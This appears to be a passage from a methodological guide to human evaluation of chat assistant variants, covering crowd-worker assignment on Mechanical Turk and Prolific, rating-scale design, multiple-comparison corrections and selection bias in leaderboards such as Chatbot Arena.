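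The 16 lists contain 20 outputs each, 320 in total, and every output appears on exactly one list. If eight workers rate each list, the study needs 128 workers and collects 2,560 ratings, eight for each output and 640 for each variant. Every worker rates five outputs from each variant, and nobody sees a prompt twice. A university using Prolific would pay $512, before adding pay for the time spent reading the instructions.

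If the team shows the variants in blocks instead, the Williams square fits this plan. Each of the four orders goes to two of the eight workers on each list, which makes 64 combinations of list and order.

A weakness of this design is that the eight people who rate an output all rate the same 19 others. If their list contains several excellent answers, all eight may rate the output a little too low, even though each reads the list in a different order. This has little effect on the variants' averages, which draw on all 16 lists, but it can distort the scores of individual outputs. The team can avoid this by dividing the prompts into new sets and groups after every 16 workers. Eight rounds give 128 different lists, and each output still gets eight ratings.

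Losing a whole list distorts the comparison more than losing a few workers. Suppose nobody completes list 1, and the five prompts that A answers there are hard enough to score one point below average. A's average then covers only the other 75 prompts and rises by 0.07 points, about as much as the standard error of the comparison. Each variant loses a different five prompts, so the errors may not cancel.

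### How Mechanical Turk could undo the plan

Mechanical Turk workers chose their own HITs, and some did one while others did dozens. If the team had posted its outputs separately, the lists above would not have determined which outputs each worker saw.

Suppose the team posted a batch of 400 ratings for each variant, and one worker did 100 of the ratings for A. If this worker's ratings were one point higher than other people's, A's average would rise by 0.25 points. If the same worker also did 100 of the ratings for B, much of the error would cancel when the variants were compared. But the worker might do none of the ratings for B, and the team would have no control over which happened.

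Posting a separate batch for each variant doesn't assign workers to groups at random, though it may look like a between-subjects design. The batch for A might go up on Monday morning and the one for B on Tuesday night, attracting different people. Workers could preview a task before accepting it, so a variant with long answers might put off those in a hurry. Someone who enjoyed rating A could also come back for B, which would make the design partly within-subjects, with an order the team didn't choose.

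*A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* compared workers recruited by surveys posted at different times and found no statistically significant difference in their demographics. But people of the same age and education can differ in leniency or care, and Karpinska and colleagues got noticeably different averages from identical tasks on different days. Barring workers from a second batch, as they did, keeps anyone from working in both groups but doesn't make the groups alike.

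Moving to another platform doesn't solve the problem. Prolific's *Can I run studies simultaneously (concurrently)?* warns that people may not start at the same time even if researchers publish several studies together. It recommends running one study and assigning participants to conditions within it.

### Assigning workers step by step

The same procedure worked on Mechanical Turk and works on its successors:

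1. **Post one task with one link.** Every worker accepts the same HIT or study, under a neutral title that doesn't mention a variant, and follows the link to the team's own web page. On Mechanical Turk, this meant one HIT with 128 places. Amazon's extra fee for HITs with ten or more workers would have added about $77, so it was tempting to post 15 smaller HITs instead. But that would have let the same person enter up to 15 times unless the page stopped them.

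2. **Bar repeat entry.** The page checks the worker's platform ID against the IDs of everyone who has already started. The platform's own limit is not enough. Prolific's *Why do I have more participants than requested?* explains that a person can open the outside link more than once and complete the study several times. Someone whose browser crashed should return to the same list at the same point, and should not get a new one. The team should also exclude people who took part in its pilot. Prolific can do this by study, or with a list of IDs if the team uses several accounts, according to Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?*

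3. **Assign a list on arrival.** After the worker has read the instructions, but before any output appears, the page takes the next list from a shuffled stack of 16. When the stack is empty, the page shuffles all 16 again. Drawing a list independently for each worker would also be random, but the numbers would be uneven. With an average of eight workers per list, some lists would typically get only three or four and others 12 or 13.

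4. **Refill abandoned lists.** If a worker gives up or runs out of time, the page puts that list back on top of the stack for the next arrival. Platforms usually replace the person automatically, but the page must know which list needs replacing. *Wakefield's Daily Tips*, a guide to software for online experiments, advises against one built-in counterbalancing tool because it doesn't take people who fail to finish into account and seems to produce uneven groups. Late withdrawals need attention too. Once all the required submissions are in, the team has to restart a Prolific study to replace one that a participant returns, according to Prolific's *Submissions guide*. Refilling evens out the numbers, but it can't correct for unequal dropout, where one condition drives away a particular kind of worker.

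5. **Record what each worker saw.** The page saves the list when it assigns it, then saves each rating with the prompt, the variant, the position and the time. Saving only at the end would lose the records of people who leave. Schuff and colleagues point out that extra logging costs only storage, and that it can spare researchers from rerunning a study. They advise replacing platform usernames with new IDs that nobody can trace back to the workers.

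6. **Test the assignment before paying anyone.** The team can simulate 128 arrivals, including some who quit, and count the results. Each output should have eight ratings, and no worker should have seen a prompt twice. A small pilot on the platform itself then shows whether real workers reach the right pages.

Prolific's Taskflow feature can handle part of steps 3 and 4. It divides the participants in one study among several web addresses, although Prolific has no built-in tool for random assignment. The team could give each of the 16 lists its own address with eight places. Prolific's *How to Set Up a Study with Multiple Conditions* explains that if someone returns a task, Taskflow gives the same task to another person. Prolific's *Taskflow* describes how to check the number of people sent to each address.

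Neither page says that Taskflow chooses addresses at random. This matters little for the 16 lists, because each list contains all four variants. Even if the early arrivals all got list 1 and were unusually strict, they would lower the ratings of A, B, C and D alike. In a between-subjects study with one address per variant, they would lower the ratings of only one variant, so a team using that design should do the random assignment on its own page.

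Few published papers give enough detail for readers to check these choices. Bojic and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2019 to 2023 that included human evaluations, and only 24 (14%) specified how the researchers had limited order effects and similar biases. The team can provide this detail in a few sentences by stating how many lists it used, how it assigned them, whether it mixed the variants, and how it ordered the outputs.

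## Choosing and wording the rating scale

Under the assignment plan, each worker reads and rates 20 answers. The rating so far has been a whole number from 1 to 7, but the team still has to decide how many numbers to offer, what each one means and how many questions to ask about each answer. These choices affect how closely workers agree and, less obviously, what they judge.

### Likert items and Likert scales

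A *Likert item* is one question with ordered answers, traditionally a statement rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A *Likert scale* is the sum or average of several items about the same thing. To build one for helpfulness, the team could ask workers how far they agree that an answer would solve their problem, that it covers what they need to know, and that they could follow it without more help, then average the three responses. A single rating of helpfulness from 1 to 7 is only an item, although many papers would call it a scale. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*. Of these, 37 used Likert questions, and only one of the 37 combined its items into a scale.

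A worker may misread one statement or have an unusual idea of what "covers" means. Averaging responses to several statements reduces the effect of such problems, which makes the score more reliable. Using several statements also lets the team calculate internal consistency, which is impossible with only one. Internal consistency, often calculated as Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely the responses to different statements rise and fall together.

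Answer points are *ordinal* if only their order has meaning, and *interval* if the steps between them are equal. Averaging treats them as interval, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 6 to 7. Amidei and colleagues think this is easier to defend for a sum of items than for a single item, because each person answers all the summed items with the same labels, while different people may read a single item differently. For single items they suggest the median, the most common answer, or tests that use only the order of the points. Few researchers follow this advice, and only three of the 68 papers that treated their ratings as interval gave a reason. The median is too coarse for the chat assistant, since A and B could both have a median of 5 while their averages differ by 0.3.

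### How many points, and what to call them

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven-point scales with clear verbal labels for most tasks. In most of the experiments they cite, seven-point scales were the most reliable and valid, and best distinguished between the items being rated. Scales with fewer points did worse, and those with more points were no more reliable. Those experiments date from 1956 to 2000, before modern chatbots. Researchers who evaluate generated text have mostly used five-point scales, which appeared in 54 of the 85 papers with rating questions in the review by Amidei and colleagues.

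A two-point scale probably has too few options. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked five people yes/no questions about texts from language models, and two of the five people asked for options such as "partly true".

A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so every worker has to lean one way. It is unclear whether an odd or even number is better for rating generated text. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) and *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) both used six points, but neither tested six against seven. The usual problem with a midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree" is that workers can use it to mean "average", "undecided" or "I couldn't tell". The team can avoid this by describing the midpoint as a definite amount of help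 and adding a separate option for workers who can't judge the answer.

If only the ends have labels, each worker has to decide what a 3 or a 5 means. A vague version of the team's question would be "How good is this answer?", with 1 labelled "bad" and 7 labelled "good". A better version is "If you had asked this question, how much of the help you needed would this answer give you?", with these points:

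| Rating | Label |
|---|---|
| 7 | All of it. I could act on this answer straight away. |
| 6 | Nearly all. A small detail is missing or unclear. |
| 5 | Most of it. I would look up one important point. |
| 4 | About half. I would look up several important points. |
| 3 | Some. I would need another source for most of it. |
| 2 | Very little. I would start again somewhere else. |
| 1 | None, or following it would make things worse. |

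The labels describe what the reader would do next, which is easier to picture than a degree of goodness. Zouhar and colleagues did something similar for translations. An older version of their 100-point scale labelled 33 as "flawed" and 66 as "good". Their version labels scores by how much repair a translation needs, from minimal proofreading to a complete retranslation.

Labels can't make workers notice an omission they don't know about, such as the missing warning about the dryer. *Human feedback is not gold standard* argues that raters look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge by fluency than by facts that take effort to check. If accuracy matters, the team should have someone list the essential facts for each prompt, then ask workers whether the answer contains them. Novikova and colleagues similarly used checkboxes for missing and added information. A different system ranked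 first on each, which a general question would have obscured.

Wording can also favour one system. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don’t You Agree?*, contrast "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" with a neutral question about how the two compare. They warn that instructions can also bias ratings. A team that has spent months reading its own system's output may pick examples of good writing that resemble it, and workers will then rate that system higher. If the chat assistant team wrote that a helpful answer "gives clear numbered steps", it would favour A. These cases are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how much such wording changes ratings. Readers usually can't check a study for biased wording, because only 8 of the 51 human evaluation studies that Schoch and colleagues surveyed reported what they had asked.

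### One question or several

Van der Lee and colleagues argue that one rating is unlikely to capture a complex quality such as fluency, and that scales of several items usually predict other outcomes much better. They make an exception for qualities that are simple, clear and one-dimensional. Several items also allow finer distinctions, since the total of five seven-point items can take 31 values, while a single item can take only 7.

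Extra questions are an inefficient way to gain precision, though. Suppose half of the noise variance in the earlier example comes from how a worker happens to read the question, and each extra question adds 10 seconds to the 45 it already takes to rate an answer. With 80 workers rating five answers per variant, asking three questions instead of one would cut the standard error of a difference from 0.081 to 0.072. Spending the same money on 36 more workers would cut it to 0.067. The better reason to ask several questions is to cover what the team means by "helpful" when it can't put that into one sentence.

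Workers who judge several criteria on the same screen, such as helpfulness, accuracy and tone, tend to give them similar scores. Novikova and colleagues had workers on the platform CrowdFlower rate the informativeness, naturalness and overall quality of 300 short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Workers rated all three criteria together in one version of the task and one criterion per task in another. On six-point items, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when workers judged the two together and -0.01 when they judged them separately.

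The researchers present this as evidence that separate tasks help workers tell criteria apart, but a correlation of zero is suspiciously low, because their definition of quality included fluency, which is much the same as naturalness. Workers also agreed so little about naturalness that noise may have hidden part of the relationship, and in the separate task they rated naturalness without seeing the input data. Meanwhile, the correlation between informativeness and quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54, so workers who rated quality separately seem to have judged mostly whether the text contained the right information.

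Separate tasks won't help if raters can't tell the criteria apart. Participants in the study by Popp and colleagues had written definitions but still found it hard to distinguish readability from fluency, or comprehensibility from understandability. Separate tasks also cost more, because someone has to read every answer again for each criterion. The chat assistant team could reasonably ask only about helpfulness in the main study, and have a second group rate accuracy or tone only if the result needs explaining.

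### Ratings against rankings and magnitude estimation

Workers can also rank outputs from best to worst. In *magnitude estimation*, they see a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and score other texts in proportion, so that a text twice as good gets 200. In *rank-based magnitude estimation*, they score the outputs of several systems relative to one another as well as to the reference.

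Novikova and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is about 0 when ratings depend only on who gives them and 1 when all workers give each text the same score. These are the results when workers judged each criterion separately:

| Criterion | Six-point item | Magnitude estimation | Rank-based magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
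| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The rank-based format was also the only one of the three to distinguish all three systems on overall quality. But when workers judged the criteria together, agreement on informativeness was higher with six-point items (0.93) than with the rank-based format (0.72). Magnitude estimation replaces a handful of points with open-ended numbers and also adds a reference, so either change could explain its higher agreement. Only the further gain from the rank-based format suggests that comparing outputs directly helps.

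Santhanam and Shaikh made a similar comparison using replies from three chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. They used a between-subjects design with 40 Mechanical Turk workers in each of four conditions. One group rated the replies on six-point items, and another ranked them from best to worst. The other two groups used rank-based magnitude estimation with a human reply as the reference. The reference score was always 100 for one of these groups, and for the other it was calculated separately for each conversation using an automatic measure.

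| Measure | Six-point items | Reference always 100 | Reference score varies | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, readability | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Consistency, coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, readability | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, coherence | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between readability and coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

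Santhanam and Shaikh's conclusion that six-point items gave the lowest consistency and agreement is only partly true. On consistency, six-point items tied with ranking for readability and scored higher than both ranking and the varying reference for coherence. Agreement counts differences in workers' leniency as disagreement, while consistency ignores them. A within-subjects design removes those differences anyway, so consistency is the more relevant measure for such a study. Workers also needed about 43 minutes with the fixed reference and 33 with six-point items, so the same budget would pay for about 30% more workers with six-point items.

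The best format also depends on which quality workers are judging. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had Prolific workers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, either by rating them on a seven-point scale or by ranking them. Workers agreed more on coherence when they ranked the summaries (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, versus 0.22 for ratings), but more on repetition when they rated them (0.27, versus 0.18 for rankings). Most summaries contained little repetition, and most ratings were the top score of 7. Workers who had to rank five such summaries without ties were often choosing at random, so allowing ties might have raised agreement.

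The low agreement on individual summaries had little effect on the comparison of systems. Steen and Markert repeatedly split their data into halves that shared no workers or articles, and correlated the systems' average scores between the halves. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.96 for ratings, and 0.91 and 0.98 for rankings.

### When workers agree about the wrong thing

When Santhanam and Shaikh fixed the reference score at 100, workers showed excellent agreement on both readability and coherence, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79. Readability is how easy a reply is to read, and coherence is whether it fits the conversation. A chatbot that answers a question about football with a simple sentence about cooking should score high on readability and low on coherence. The correlation suggests that many workers formed one overall impression of each reply, compared it with the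 human reply, and entered roughly the same number twice. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers anchored on the reference score, an effect they later tested in their 2020 study with Karduni.

Agreement shows that workers are responding to the same thing, which may not be what the researchers asked about. If everyone rated longer answers as more helpful, agreement would be high, but the study would be measuring length. A measure has *validity* if it captures what it is supposed to capture.

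The correlation of 0.1 with six-point items may also be wrong. Coherent replies may be more readable, and noise in individual ratings could have hidden the relationship. Nobody knows the true correlation for these replies, so the study can't show which format was more valid.

The team can test validity by planting outputs with known faults. It could pair the question about red wine with a well-written answer about removing ink, which should get a lower rating for helpfulness but not for readability. It could also scramble the steps of a good answer without changing any facts. If every rating falls regardless of the fault, workers are rating their general impression, and the team should report one criterion instead of several.

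### Whether ratings can be averaged at all

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object more fundamentally to ranking AI systems by average rating. Doing so assumes that each rating measures how much value the reader gets from a text, in units that can be added up. They doubt this because workers may not see the steps between points as equal, different workers may use different parts of the scale, and an average can hide a rare but dangerous failure. For example, an assistant that scores 6 on 79 answers and 1 on an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia still averages 5.94, though nobody would release it.

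They also prove that rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose all of A's answers deserve 5.4, which workers round to 5. Half of B's answers deserve 4.6 and half deserve 5.6, which workers round to 5 and 6. A is better by 0.3 on average, but B's average rating is higher by 0.5. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, as they usually are when researchers compare variants of one system.

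Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared five-point ratings with their own method, in which workers read five stories from each system and then state the percentage chance that one system is a better writer than another. Ninety workers used both methods to evaluate stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The researchers expected larger models to beat smaller ones. From earlier research, they also expected readers to prefer human stories to the smallest model's but not to the largest model's.

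| Comparison | Expected result | Difference in average rating | Average stated chance that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest and smallest model | First better | 0.64 | 69% |
| Third and second-smallest model | First better | 0.32 (not significant) | 63% |
| Largest and third model | First better | 0.24 (not significant) | 58% |
| Human and smallest model | First better | 0.82 | 58% |
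| Human and largest model | No difference | -0.39 | 54% (not significant) |

By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's count, ratings recovered two of the five expected results and the stated chances recovered all five. That count overstates the contrast, because two of the ratings' three failures were differences in the expected direction that missed statistical significance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out low power as the explanation, estimating power at close to 100% for every test at the observed effects. That estimate can't be right for those two tests, because if the true difference equals an observed difference that missed significance, a repeat of the study has less than an even chance of finding a significant difference. Their own method, the stated chances, also favoured the second-smallest model over the smallest by more than it favoured human writers over the smallest, which is odd because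 the human stories were supposed to be as good as the largest model's.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the method gives the probability of a preference but not its size. The team could therefore learn that B is almost certainly better than A without learning whether the improvement is large enough to matter. They also acknowledge that some workers don't understand probability.

Rounding to whole points barely biases an answer's average rating, because workers' opinions vary and they don't all round the same way. Under the earlier illustrative values, noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so an answer that deserves 5.4 gets a mixture of 4s, 5s, 6s and 7s that averages very close to 5.4. Rounding causes a noticeable bias only if workers are nearly unanimous or the ratings cluster at one end of the scale.

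The problem of unequal steps between points is harder to dismiss. Amidei and colleagues cite work by Norman that found standard tests fairly robust on ordinal data, but also work by Liddell and Kruschke that found false positives, missed differences and distorted effect sizes. For each point from 2 to 7, the team can compare the shares of A's and B's ratings that are at or above that point. If B's share is never lower than A's and higher at least once, B has the higher average however unequal the steps are, provided that the steps are the same for all workers. If B's share is higher at some points and lower at others, the result depends on the spacing, and an ordinal regression is a useful additional check because it uses only the order of the points.

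### Labelled points and sliders since 2024

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend replacing the points with a continuous scale, but later evidence gives little reason to expect an improvement. For *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers rate how positive 100 Amazon product reviews were, with ten ratings per review in each of six formats. A slider did as well as a fully labelled seven-point scale. Both had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings. A blank line that workers clicked on, which avoids the influence of a slider's starting position, had a lower intraclass correlation of 0.64. Asking separate questions about positive and negative feelings generally lowered agreement too, to between 0.60 and 0.65. Product reviews usually make their writer's opinion plain, so agreement about helpfulness would probably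 be lower in every format.

Contrary to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's advice, Zouhar and colleagues replaced a slider with steps of 5 points out of 100 and described each of five bands. They tested the change on translations shown one at a time. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and translators marked more errors per segment (3.5 against 2.8), though each segment took about 10% longer. The translators preferred the steps and descriptions. But the new version also had clearer guidelines and a detailed tutorial, so the descriptions may account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers used only part of the data, the systems' ranking was about equally stable in both versions (0.962 and 0.964).

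They then ranked systems by average score, and they count the simplicity of this method as an advantage over rankings that require a statistical model. The steps on their scale may still not be equal, but an average of 82 at least has a stated meaning, since it falls just below the band for translations that need little or no proofreading.

### Scales in between- and within-subjects designs

Clear labels matter most in a between-subjects study, where differences in workers' leniency don't cancel. If clear labels halved the variance of leniency in the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.25, a between-subjects study would need 86 workers per system instead of 136 to reach a standard error of 0.1. A within-subjects study would need 36 workers in either case.

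Neither a between-subjects nor a within-subjects design cancels out differences in how much of the scale workers use. If three workers who stay between 4 and 5 each rate A half a point above B, and a fourth who ranges from 1 to 7 rates B two points above A, B comes out ahead by 0.125 on average. The fourth worker may feel more strongly, or may just like extreme numbers. Showing all workers the same poor and excellent examples, as suggested earlier, should narrow such differences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such examples work best when there is one correct output, as in translation, and less well when good outputs can take many forms.

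Ratings that cluster at the top of the scale cause trouble in both designs. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), 44% of users' ratings of their conversations with a chatbot were the top score of 5. An expert who reviewed 50 of those conversations gave 27 a lower score. Steen and Markert left fluency out of their study because recent summarisers were too fluent to tell apart, and today's chat assistants are even more fluent.

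A ceiling makes measured differences smaller than the real ones. Suppose opinions of A's answers vary with a standard deviation of one point, and 44% of A's ratings are 7s because workers can't go higher. If B is truly 0.3 points better, its measured lead is about 0.21. If 62% of A's ratings are 7s, the measured lead is about 0.16. Ratings also vary less near the ceiling, so the loss of power is smaller than these figures suggest, but the team would still underestimate the improvement.

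When the same worker rates both systems, the worker's leniency also stops cancelling out at the top of the scale. A strict worker may give A a 4 and B a 5, while a generous one who sees the same difference gives both a 7, so the ratings don't show it. If a pilot shows A's ratings bunched at 7, the team can choose harder prompts, make the top label more demanding, or have workers compare answers side by side. Adding points at the bottom of the scale wouldn't help, because almost nobody would use them.

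## Comparing more than two system variants

A study of k variants has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is one pair for two variants, six for the chat assistant's four, and 45 for ten. Each additional pair tested is another chance of a false positive. Adding variants also makes it more likely that the highest average is partly due to luck.

### How false positives add up

A test at the 5% level will show a difference between two equally good variants 5% of the time. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If workers also rate two more qualities, such as accuracy and tone, the number of tests rises to 18 and the chance to 60%.

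The six comparisons among four variants aren't independent, because each variant appears in three of them. If A gets low ratings by chance, B, C and D all look better than A. False positives therefore tend to come in groups, and the chance of at least one is about 20% if the four averages are equally precise. With three unrelated criteria, it rises to about 49%, which is still far too high for a team that will release a variant based on the result.

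### Correcting for six comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses (van der Lee et al.). With six tests, a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two variants were equally good) has to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, for the result to count as significant. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

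The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the averages are 5.00 for A, 5.32 for B, 5.06 for C and 5.24 for D, and every difference has a standard error of 0.1.

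| Comparison | Difference | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.32 | 0.0014 | 0.0083 | Significant |
| B and C | 0.26 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 | Significant |
| D and A | 0.24 | 0.0164 | 0.0125 | Not significant, so stop |
| D and C | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.0167 | Not significant |
| B and D | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| C and A | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Not significant |

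Without a correction, the first three differences would be significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only B's lead over A would be significant, because the p-value for B's lead over C is 0.0093, which is above the threshold of 0.0083. With the Holm correction, B's lead over C is also significant.

Tukey's method compares every variant with every other. With four variants, the six differences come from only four averages, so the method bases its threshold on how far apart the highest and lowest averages would fall by chance. In a large study, a difference then has to exceed 2.57 standard errors, slightly less than Bonferroni's 2.64. The method assumes that all the differences are about equally precise. That may not be true in a within-subjects study, for example if workers disagree much more about B than about C, and Holm is then the safer choice.

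Dunnett's method compares several variants with one baseline. The team wants to know whether B, C or D improves on A, so it can name those three comparisons in advance and leave out the other three. The threshold falls to 2.35 standard errors, so D's lead of 0.24 over A now counts as significant, although the ratings have not changed.

| Method | Comparisons | Smallest significant difference | Extra ratings needed to keep 80% power |
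|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | One | 0.20 | None |
| Dunnett | Three, with A | 0.24 | 30% |
| Bonferroni | Three, with A | 0.24 | 33% |
| Tukey | All six | 0.26 | 48% |
| Bonferroni | All six | 0.26 | 54% |

The saving is real only if the team names the comparisons before it sees any ratings. If it looks at all six differences and then picks the three largest, the risk of a false positive is the same as with six tests. B and D both beat A in this example, but because the team named only three comparisons, the study hasn't shown that B beats D. The team can still release B as its best guess, or choose D if D is cheaper to run.

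A between-subjects study can gain a little more precision by assigning extra workers to the baseline, A, because A is part of every comparison. With three other variants, the best split gives A about 1.7 times as many workers as each of the others. This reduces the variance of each estimated difference from A by about 7% compared with an equal split of the same number of workers.

Corrections for multiple comparisons matter less when a team is only looking for ideas. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that researchers often have no specific hypothesis about which variant of their system will do best, and they suggest treating such studies as exploratory. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) takes this approach. It reports no p-values and treats the differences between age groups and between political groups as hypotheses for a larger study.

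### Why the winner's score is too high

If all four variants have a true average rating of 5, and their measured averages have independent standard errors of 0.1, the highest measured average will be about 5.10 on average across repeated studies. It will be above 5 in 15 studies out of 16. The error comes from picking the highest-scoring variant and reporting its score as if the team had measured only that variant. With ten equally good variants, the winner's score would be about 0.15 too high on average, and with 27, about 0.20.

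A multiple-comparison correction doesn't remove this exaggeration and can make it worse. If B is truly 0.2 points better than A, only estimates above 0.26 pass the Bonferroni threshold for six tests, so every significant estimate overstates B's lead by at least 30%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. Some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. To show how much scores can differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

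Arena, which runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it publishes the better of two noisy scores. With intervals of about 21 points either side, publishing the better score from two identical copies would add about six points on average. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, though this gain shrinks as new votes come in.

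Measuring the winner again on data that was not used to choose it removes the selection error. Arena said that if more than ten variants had been tested in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. The new votes remove the error only if the score is calculated from them alone. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count, the 2,000 new ones reduce the error to three-fifths of its size.

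The chat assistant team can run a second study with just A and the winner. Under the earlier illustrative values, a university would pay $144 for 36 new workers to each rate ten outputs from both variants. The single comparison needs no correction. The prompts should also be new, because if B won partly by happening to give good answers to the first 80 prompts, new workers who rate the same answers will repeat the error.

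### What else differs between the variants

Variants often differ in length unintentionally. If B was meant to be more accurate but its outputs are also twice as long, workers may favor it for the extra detail, or just for the impression of effort. Headings and bullet points can have a similar effect. The team should report the average length and the format of each variant's outputs.

Adjusting the ratings for length afterwards can take away credit that an answer deserves. For example, an answer about red wine may be longer because it includes the warning about the dryer. It is better to add a version of A to the study that writes answers as long as B's.

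Random variation in the outputs is easier to overlook. Language models usually give a different answer each time, and in the plan so far, each variant answers each prompt only once. Suppose the quality of a variant's answers to the same prompt varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Over 80 prompts, this variation alone gives the difference between two variants a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the standard error of 0.06 in the plan with 128 workers. Recruiting more workers wouldn't reduce it, because they would all read the same answers. In that plan, eight workers rate each output, so the team could instead generate eight answers per prompt and show each worker a different one. The standard error from this variation would fall to 0.03, at almost no cost. Picking the best of several answers by hand would be unfair unless users will also get hand-picked answers.

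The prompts can also favour one variant. If the developers of C spent weeks improving its answers to the same 80 prompts, C's rating will overstate how well it handles questions from users. Even training on similar prompts can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much the training would raise the model's win rate with human voters. The result is still a good reason to set aside prompts that no developer has seen.

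### Separating two changes

When a team wants to test two changes, a *factorial design* includes every combination of them. Suppose B runs on a newly trained model, C has rewritten instructions, and D has both. The averages from the earlier example then form a square:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A: 5.00 | C: 5.06 |
| New model | B: 5.32 | D: 5.24 |

The new model adds 0.32 points with the old instructions and 0.18 with the new ones, an average of 0.25. The new instructions add 0.06 with the old model and subtract 0.08 with the new one, an average of −0.01. If the team had compared only A and D, it would have found a lead of 0.24 and might have attributed it to the new instructions.

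All four variants contribute to each of these averages, so their standard error is 0.07 instead of 0.1. The design gives a much less precise estimate of how much the two changes interfere with each other. The new model's benefit is 0.14 points smaller with the new instructions, but this difference has a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used a larger factorial design to separate length from accuracy. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, combining two lengths with six levels or kinds of error. A group of 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows scores for four of the 12 variants, calculated with the chess rating system Elo on the same scale as Chatbot Arena. Each variant started at 1000.

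| Answers | Workers, 100 words | Workers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

Long answers with major errors scored higher than short correct ones among workers (1025 against 970) but lower among experts (892 against 1029). In the workers' comparisons, halving an answer's length lowered its score by 88 to 121 points, while adding major errors lowered it by only 33 to 66. The experts' scores are rough because a variant could appear in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but their penalty for errors was several times larger than the workers'. Short answers also contain less information, so preferring longer ones isn't necessarily a mistake, though that preference is harder to defend when the long answer gives bad advice, such as one that recommended ten cups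 of coffee a day for stress.

### When workers cannot rate every variant

Having every rater judge every output soon becomes impractical. For *Response drift across frontier large language models*, 47 volunteers each rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, which took about 60 hours per person. Paying them all $12 an hour would have cost about $34,000 before fees. Crowd workers can instead each rate a few outputs from every variant, as in the plan with 16 lists, but this doesn't work if each output is a long conversation or there are too many variants for one session.

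A *balanced incomplete block design* gives each worker only some of the variants, chosen so that every pair meets equally often. Seven variants, A to G, fit into seven groups of three:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC

Each variant is in three groups, and each pair of variants appears together in exactly one group. With 140 workers, 20 would rate each group, so 60 would rate each variant. The team should compare variants within workers rather than rely on plain averages, because A's 60 workers may be more generous than C's. A mixed-effects model, which the next section describes, adjusts for these differences between workers. For the same total number of ratings, within-worker comparisons in this design are about 78% as precise as they would be if everyone rated all seven variants.

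### When a score depends on the competition

When workers rank outputs or choose between them, a system's share of wins depends on which systems it was compared with. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) examined this problem in an annual translation competition in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. Expert judges ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, drawn at random from a pool containing every system's output and a human translation. A system's official score was the percentage of its comparisons that it won or tied.

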